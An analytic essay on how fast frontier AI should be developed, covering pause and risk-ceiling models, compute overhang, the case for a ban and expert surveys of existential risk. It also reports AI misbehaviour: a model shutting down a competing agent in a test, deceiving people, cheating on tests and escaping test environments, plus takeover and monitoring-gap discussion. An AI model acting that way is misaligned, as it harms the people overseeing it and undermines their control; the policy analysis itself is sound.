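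Gan's main policy is to learn first and develop afterwards. For 12 months, the labs put all their computing power into safety research. They then follow the path they would have taken at full speed, but a year later. By that time their computing power has quadrupled, so one eighth of it can do the capability research that used to take half, leaving seven eighths for safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes fully productive research. If research is only 69 percent as productive, the model's formulas give about 88 percent at full speed. The results in the table assume fully productive research.

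| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 2% | 13% | All |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 9% (and breaks the ceiling) | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

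Customers would get no AI services for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13 percent because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the value comes near the end. Few AI companies could survive 30 months without revenue unless a government paid them. The 7.5-month version seems much more realistic, but it keeps the ceiling only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

The ceiling alone guarantees little safety. Companies could obey it throughout and still be as dangerous as at full speed, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's policies do better because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on cumulative risk would address the problem directly.

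The inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which offers them only "for the sake of example". It imagines that outside assessors put the risk at 75 percent at full speed and at about 40 percent under a cap on risk. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the gap between these numbers, treating the cap as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured this productivity. If the second number had been 60 percent instead of 40 and the model were refitted, even the best rule would narrowly fail to meet the same ceiling and deadline.

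The starting risk is also higher than the median estimates of 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers gave in surveys Gan cites. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent, even a perfect slowdown can remove only 10 percentage points, while customers lose as much as before.

### When the time is wasted

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. Under Gan's version of the minimum shares, only 7.7 percent of computing power goes to capability research, and the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. In that case, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

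These increases are based on the assumption that ζ, the exponent that links danger to speed, is 1. If ζ were higher, going slowly would lower transition risk even if nobody learned anything. When Gan varies how safety research works, minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, so they seem worthwhile unless one is very pessimistic about that research.

Under a risk ceiling, by contrast, labs have to wait until they know enough, so weaker safety research lengthens the delay. It grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive as Gan assumes and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Both are far longer than the year the rival needs to catch up.

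People who favour a slowdown also disagree about when it should come. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, because the knowledge gained during the pause reduces risk from then on.

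A later pause looks better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. That difference is small next to the benefit of pausing at all. But in the main scenario, a pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk.

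### What happens to the computing power

A pause can create an overhang, meaning unused computing power or methods that would let capability jump once the restriction ends. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause, so research restarts at twice its former speed. Reaching the final level of capability then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays it by only about five months.

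In Gan's model, a pause followed by this catch-up lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during the pause, because the labs rush through the stage with the most dangerous models. But that result again assumes a ζ of 1. If ζ is 2 and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the faster climb adds more transition risk than it removes in state risk, and the same pause raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7 points. The pause does harm if ζ is above about 1.6.

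The same growth in computing power makes capability growth after the pause safer if a limit on capability research outlasts the pause. Learning first and developing afterwards relies on such a limit. Labs restart capability research at its original speed, using an eighth of their computing power, and use the rest for safety. A government that plans a pause therefore also needs a rule for how research restarts. If the pause ends because an international agreement has collapsed, there may be nobody left to enforce that rule.

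Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how bad such a collapse could be. Under Plan A, governments would hold back AI software while computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the added computing power would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

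These estimates are probably too extreme. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that more chips can't speed up some research, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce results. If a tenth of the year is spent on such waiting, the takeoff would last at least five weeks even with unlimited computing power. That is still far too short for governments to respond to much.

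Plan A relies on a threat to keep the agreement from collapsing. The United States would keep nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would keep its own in Canada, within American reach. A country that broke the agreement would lose its computing power. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in retaliation, and a lasting solution would also mean destroying chip factories and much of the economy.

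Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing power instead and letting software improve slowly. If the agreement fails, there is then less computing power to race with. One drawback is that large models that reason in plain language are probably easier to check than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. Better software can also leak to secret projects, unlike a data centre. But if this approach goes badly, governments can add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying chips they had already paid for.

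### Other ways a pause could fail

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Besides creating an overhang, a pause prolongs exposure to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. Most of the other harms come from bad timing, evasion, poor design or politics.

A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, and people may then refuse to pause when it would do more good. Even a call that governments ignore could discredit the people who made it if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter is a partial test. Developers did not pause and no catastrophe followed, but three years later the heads of leading companies were asking for a slowdown. The letter's failure evidently did not discredit the idea of a slowdown, though the Hugging Face incident probably helped revive it. The AI Futures Project's staff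 disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but they all want to try moderate limits immediately so that officials gain experience.

Evasion is harder to deal with. AI development could move to less scrupulous companies and countries, or continue in secret. If a pause exempted national security, work could shift into military programmes with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A treaty could cause conflict if countries accused each other of cheating. The campaign for a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically decisive and make them compete harder.

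Supporters of an American slowdown reply that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy American models and methods, and that the United States could speed up again if China got close. This argument is fair for a slowdown of up to a year, but it doesn't cover military programmes, which a government can exempt from its own rules.

Badly designed rules could slow down useful products and create paperwork without reducing the real danger. Supporters of pacing worry about this too. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run cap on risk the best of its options, but admits that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder than a cap on risk but harder to abuse.

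Bostrom also fears that enforcement could push politics toward totalitarianism and that a brief pause could become permanent. He compares launching to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. A fixed end date would make endless delay less likely, but every developer would then know when to be ready to race. International enforcement has to be strict to keep the least cooperative countries from getting ahead, but strict enforcement would also keep any country from resuming when the others refuse to.

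The political effects are the most speculative on the list. A pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over limited resources. A campaign for one could radicalise some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite and play down the danger. In September, however, several of the companies' leaders did roughly the opposite, and the strongest resistance came from the White House. Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign might help, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

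He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are only a few months long, so it can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. A government moratorium or a treaty could last longer, but would involve more of the failures on the list.

### The case for a ban

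According to Bostrom's summary of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Such a broad ban would largely prevent an overhang. Banning only the training of advanced models would let chips and methods pile up, and banning only the chips would let algorithms keep improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than two after ten years, and inspectors could not find every pair of chips.

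A ban would require controlling what researchers may study and publish, which makes Bostrom's worry about an oppressive enforcement system more serious. It would also make cheating more rewarding, because a small secret programme is more valuable when nobody else has much computing power.

Whether a ban is worth these risks depends heavily on how dangerous the alternative is. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, r the chance if the ban works and f the chance if it fails. If q is the probability that it works, the ban lowers the overall risk when

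q(p − r) > (1 − q)(f − p)

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster. If the risk of disaster is 95 percent without a ban (p), 5 percent if a ban works (r) and 99 percent if it fails (f), a ban is worth trying even with only a 5 percent chance of working. On their view, most of the failures on Bostrom's list would return the world to a course already headed for disaster.

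Somebody who puts p, the risk without a ban, at 10 percent has much more to lose from a failed ban. If the risk is 2 percent when the ban works (r) and 30 percent when it fails (f), the ban needs a better than 71 percent chance of working to lower the overall risk. A limited slowdown might lower the risk only to 5 percent if it worked and raise it only to 12 percent if it failed. It would then need a 29 percent chance of working, or a higher one if we also count the delay to medicines and income.

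## How precisely can the trade-off be stated?

The case for trying a ban on advanced AI depends heavily on whether the existential risk without one is nearer 10 percent or 95 percent, and nobody has measured that risk. Nearly every model of speed and safety relies on at least one unmeasured number like this, so only some answers about the trade-off deserve confidence.

### A claim that could be false

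The claim that slowing AI by a year would cut the risk is hard to disagree with because it leaves so much unspecified. It could mean that powerful AI arrives a year later or that takeoff lasts a year longer, and the risk could be anything from human extinction to a bad pandemic. The table shows one way to make the claim precise.

| What the claim has to specify | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which speed changes | Takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts |
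| By how much and for how long | From 18 months to 30, once |
| What else changes | A quarter of computing power goes to safety research, and China observes the same limit |
| Which catastrophe | A permanent loss of human control over AI |
| Over what period | Until the end of 2050 |
| Whose interests count | Those of everyone alive today |

The claim then becomes that, if the United States and China both stretch the takeoff to 30 months under these conditions, the chance of permanently losing control of AI by 2050 will be at least five percentage points lower. This could be false if safety research achieves too little in the extra year or a secret programme overtakes the official ones. The last row affects whether the reduction is worth a year's delay to medicines and income, but not whether the claim is true.

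Many apparent contradictions between models come from different entries in this table. Acceleration lowers risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model because all technology speeds up together and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Growing wealth makes survival possible in their second model because a planner keeps tightening safety and γ is above 1. Bostrom's best delays are short because he counts only the lifespans of people alive today.

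The trade-off also depends on which catastrophe is counted. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The article concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. That is reasonable advice for a government preparing for disasters in general, but someone who cares most about the very long run still needs a separate estimate for extinction, because a policy can reduce the risk of lesser catastrophes without affecting the risk of extinction, or vice versa.

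Even a well-formed claim is hard to check afterwards, because it compares two histories and only one of them will happen. If humanity still controls AI in 2050, supporters and critics of the slowdown can both say they expected that. Adding a prediction that people can test sooner helps. For example, supporters could predict that methods developed during the extra year will halve the rate at which models break out of test environments.

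### Which numbers come from measurement?

| Quantity | Values in use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of frontier AI | About twice the earlier pace | Measurement at one company |
| Danger from AI | "Low" for present models, 5 to 75 percent for much stronger ones | Judgment |
| Response of danger to speed (ζ) | 0 to 2 | Assumption |
| Safety progress | Launch risk falls by 1 to 90 percent a year | Assumption |
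| Natural background hazard | Below one in 870,000 a year | Upper limit from the historical record |
| Human-made background hazard | About 0.1 percent a year | Judgment |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 1 to 3 | Estimates from people's choices at present incomes |

Speed is the best-measured quantity concerning AI, but the measurement is still rough. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's overall estimate is a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3. The result surprised well-informed people such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

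Estimates of safety progress involve much more guesswork. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk of launching a superintelligence in 2022 at 50 percent. This lies between Toby Ord's 10 percent for the century, which assumes serious safety work, and the 90 percent or more that the paper considers possible without any. It then guesses that each year of research removes about one percentage point. Its second approach is to suggest that alignment might take about 50 years to solve, but this restates the same guess, since removing 50 points at one a year takes 50 years.

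Researchers could measure part of this, for example how much a new training method reduces cheating in tests. To turn that into a change in the hazard rate, they would also need to know how often cheating leads to catastrophe, and there are no past cases from which to estimate that.

Two sources give similar figures for human-made background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took 0.1 percent a year from Nicholas Stern's review. Ord puts the risk from all human causes this century at about one in six. Subtracting the 10 percent he assigns to AI leaves about 7 percent, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. But Ord's numbers are personal judgments, so the agreement is only weak support for the figure.

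Economists have evidence about γ only at present incomes. In Jones's model, raising γ from 1.5 to 2 roughly halves the one-off extinction risk worth taking for 10 percent growth.

### What experts and forecasters believe

The main evidence about the danger itself is opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 responded, or 15 percent. The earlier surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked more broadly how AI that matches people at every task would turn out.

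Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues instead ran a tournament for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting short-term events) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported the opinions of an audience at Harvard University.

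| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | – |
| AI researchers, 2019 | The same | 2% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
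| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | – |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% | 50.5% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Their median estimate of the chance that losing control of AI causes extinction or disempowerment is twice their median for AI causing it in any way, which includes loss of control. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently matters. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger's work, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

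The median also hides a wide spread. On the first 2023 question, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16 percent, about three times the median of 5 percent. Someone calculating expected losses who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. News reports that give only the median make researchers sound less worried as a group than they are.

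Superforecasters thought human extinction from AI was about one eighth as likely as the experts did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so it didn't count a future where billions of people live under the permanent control of AI. The tournament's estimates should therefore be lower than the survey's even if everyone agreed about the danger.

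Good forecasters of ordinary events may also be poor judges of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved it in July 2025. The researchers in the 2023 survey made a similar mistake, expecting AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Underestimating capability is a reason not to defer to the lowest risk estimates, though it doesn't prove that the forecasters underestimated the danger too.

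The Harvard figure is high mostly because people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. Knowledge of the arguments may also matter. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This could mean the arguments are persuasive, or that worried people are more likely to study them.

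Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress (5 percent much slower), 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress (16 percent much faster). The question is unusually clear because it excludes rivalry between projects. But it doesn't separate danger from benefits, so a respondent could have chosen faster progress because of new medicines while believing that it increased the risk. The answers also predate the acceleration of 2026.

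Most of these surveys ask for a single probability, but the trade-off depends on the difference between the risk at high speed and the risk at low speed. An answer of 10 percent could come from someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent at any speed, and so has no safety reason to slow down. It could also come from someone who expects a 30 percent risk at high speed and 5 percent at low speed, and gives high speed a one in five chance.

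In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects realistic policies to lower the risk but still leave it exceptionally high. This second estimate is too vague to show how much a given slowdown would reduce the risk.

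Individual estimates can also change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November, other prominent researchers had become much more alarmed. New evidence should change people's minds, but changes this large show that the earlier evidence left the size of the risk very uncertain.

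### Why past survival is weak evidence

For natural disasters, we can estimate extinction risk from the historical record instead of relying on opinion. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the yearly risk could be without making humanity's survival so far very surprising. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 870,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 10 percent. A higher risk would make that chance even smaller, so the true risk is probably below one in 870,000. Counting only the 200,000 years of our own species gives a limit ten times as high.

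The same method gives almost no information about the risk from AI. ChatGPT came out four years ago. Even if each year since then had carried a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of getting this far, so four years of survival rule out only risks above 44 percent a year. To show by this method that a company had kept within a cap of 1 percent a month, inspectors would need about 19 years without a catastrophe. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout those years, but AI companies replace their best models every few months.

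Researchers also disagree about whether survivors can use their own history to estimate risk at all. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people will underestimate the rate of any kind of disaster that tends to prevent observers from existing. Suppose half of 100 planets suffer a huge asteroid impact, and nine in ten of these impacts end the chance of intelligent life. Observers then appear on the 50 planets without an impact and on five of the others. Only five of these 55 planets, or 9 percent, have an impact in their past, although the true rate is 50 percent.

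Teruji Thomas argues against this supposed bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One argument against it is that our existence is evidence too. If impacts were that common and deadly, only 55 of the 100 planets would have observers, whereas nearly all would if impacts were rare. With common impacts, the chance that a given planet both has observers and has escaped an impact is 50 percent, exactly the share of planets that escaped. On this reasoning, the lower chance that observers exist cancels the higher chance that they see a clean record, so a clean record supports a low risk as usual. Philosophers disagree about whether to count one's own existence as evidence in this way, in the debate over the self-indication assumption.

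For natural risks, other species provide a partial check, because humans can observe the extinction of mammals that had no part in human evolution. For AI, the dispute hardly matters yet, because four years is too short to rule out much even if survivors can take their record at face value.

### Can outsiders assess the danger today?

Judging existing models ought to be easier than forecasting, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still describes risk in words instead of probabilities. It covers several of the company's models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The report calls strong hidden capabilities "unlikely" and unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low"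 in February to "low", partly because Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent in a test.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

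The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions before publication. Critics quoted by Mother Jones still doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, faster progress removes that protection sooner. The assessment is also far too imprecise to support a cap on risk. A company and a regulator could both call the risk "low" while one meant a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and the other meant 1 percent.

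Better access has improved assessments of the risk but has not made them numerical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a much deeper investigation, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR estimated AI's speed-up numerically, with a confidence interval, but still described the danger only in words.

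### Conclusions that don't need exact numbers

A decision often depends only on which of two effects is larger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the one percentage point of existential risk that a year of safety research might remove with the risk that builds up in that year from nuclear war, climate change and natural causes. Based on Ord's figures, the risk from those sources is about 0.003 percentage points a year, so a delay would still reduce total risk even if the estimate of safety progress were 100 times too high. Adding engineered pandemics and other future technologies raises the yearly risk to about 0.1 points. A delay would then reduce total risk only if the estimate were less than about ten times too high, and a larger error is quite possible for a guess.

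We can use the model of launch dates to calculate how far the launch risk must fall during one year for waiting that year to be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that nobody launches during the wait and that a successful launch would end the background danger. The table uses a background existential hazard of 0.1 percent a year for humanity and ordinary mortality of 0.75 percent a year for people alive today. It gives each required fall as a percentage of the launch risk itself, so a fall of 10 percent would take a 5 percent risk to 4.5 percent.

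| Risk of launching now | Fall needed to improve humanity's chance | Fall needed to improve the chance of a person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 75% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 14% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The lower the risk of launching now, the faster safety research must progress to justify waiting a year. If the risk is very high, almost any progress would be enough. If it is 1 percent, progress would have to be rapid, and for the wait to benefit people alive today, the research would have to remove most of the danger within the year. Any of these conclusions could change if a rival wouldn't wait.

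Thresholds also show which disagreements matter. The tournament's forecasts of 0.38 and 3 percent are both above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28 percent for immediate extinction and below Jones's limit of 4.9 percent with γ at 2, so switching forecasts doesn't change the result under either limit. For anyone choosing between these limits, the value of a year of life is therefore worth debating before the forecasts. Differences among AI researchers' forecasts do matter, because they fall on both sides of Jones's limit of about 10 percent with γ at 1.5. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least that probability. All these limits compare AI with no AI, so they can't be used on their own to decide how fast to build it.

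A range for a very uncertain input is more useful if it comes with the value at which the advice changes. Gan gives such thresholds for the productivity of safety research. A regulator who wanted to promise both a risk ceiling and a 12-month deadline would only need to know whether that productivity was below 57 percent of the main scenario's value (too low to keep both promises) or above 69 percent (high enough). Nobody can answer that question yet, but it is more manageable than estimating the total probability of doom.

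Some policies can be ranked without the missing numbers. In Gan's model, a pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research is never more dangerous than an equally long pause that gives it to customers, even if the safety research achieves nothing. This ranking would change only if the safety research also helped developers build more capable models. Similarly, researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about speed, but 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

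Other rankings of policies change easily with the assumptions. Whether an early pause is better than a late one depends on how long safety knowledge stays useful and to what extent stronger models help produce it. If safety research makes less progress than expected, fixed shares of computing power lead to more danger, while a risk ceiling leads to a longer delay, so a regulator choosing between them has to decide which outcome would be worse.
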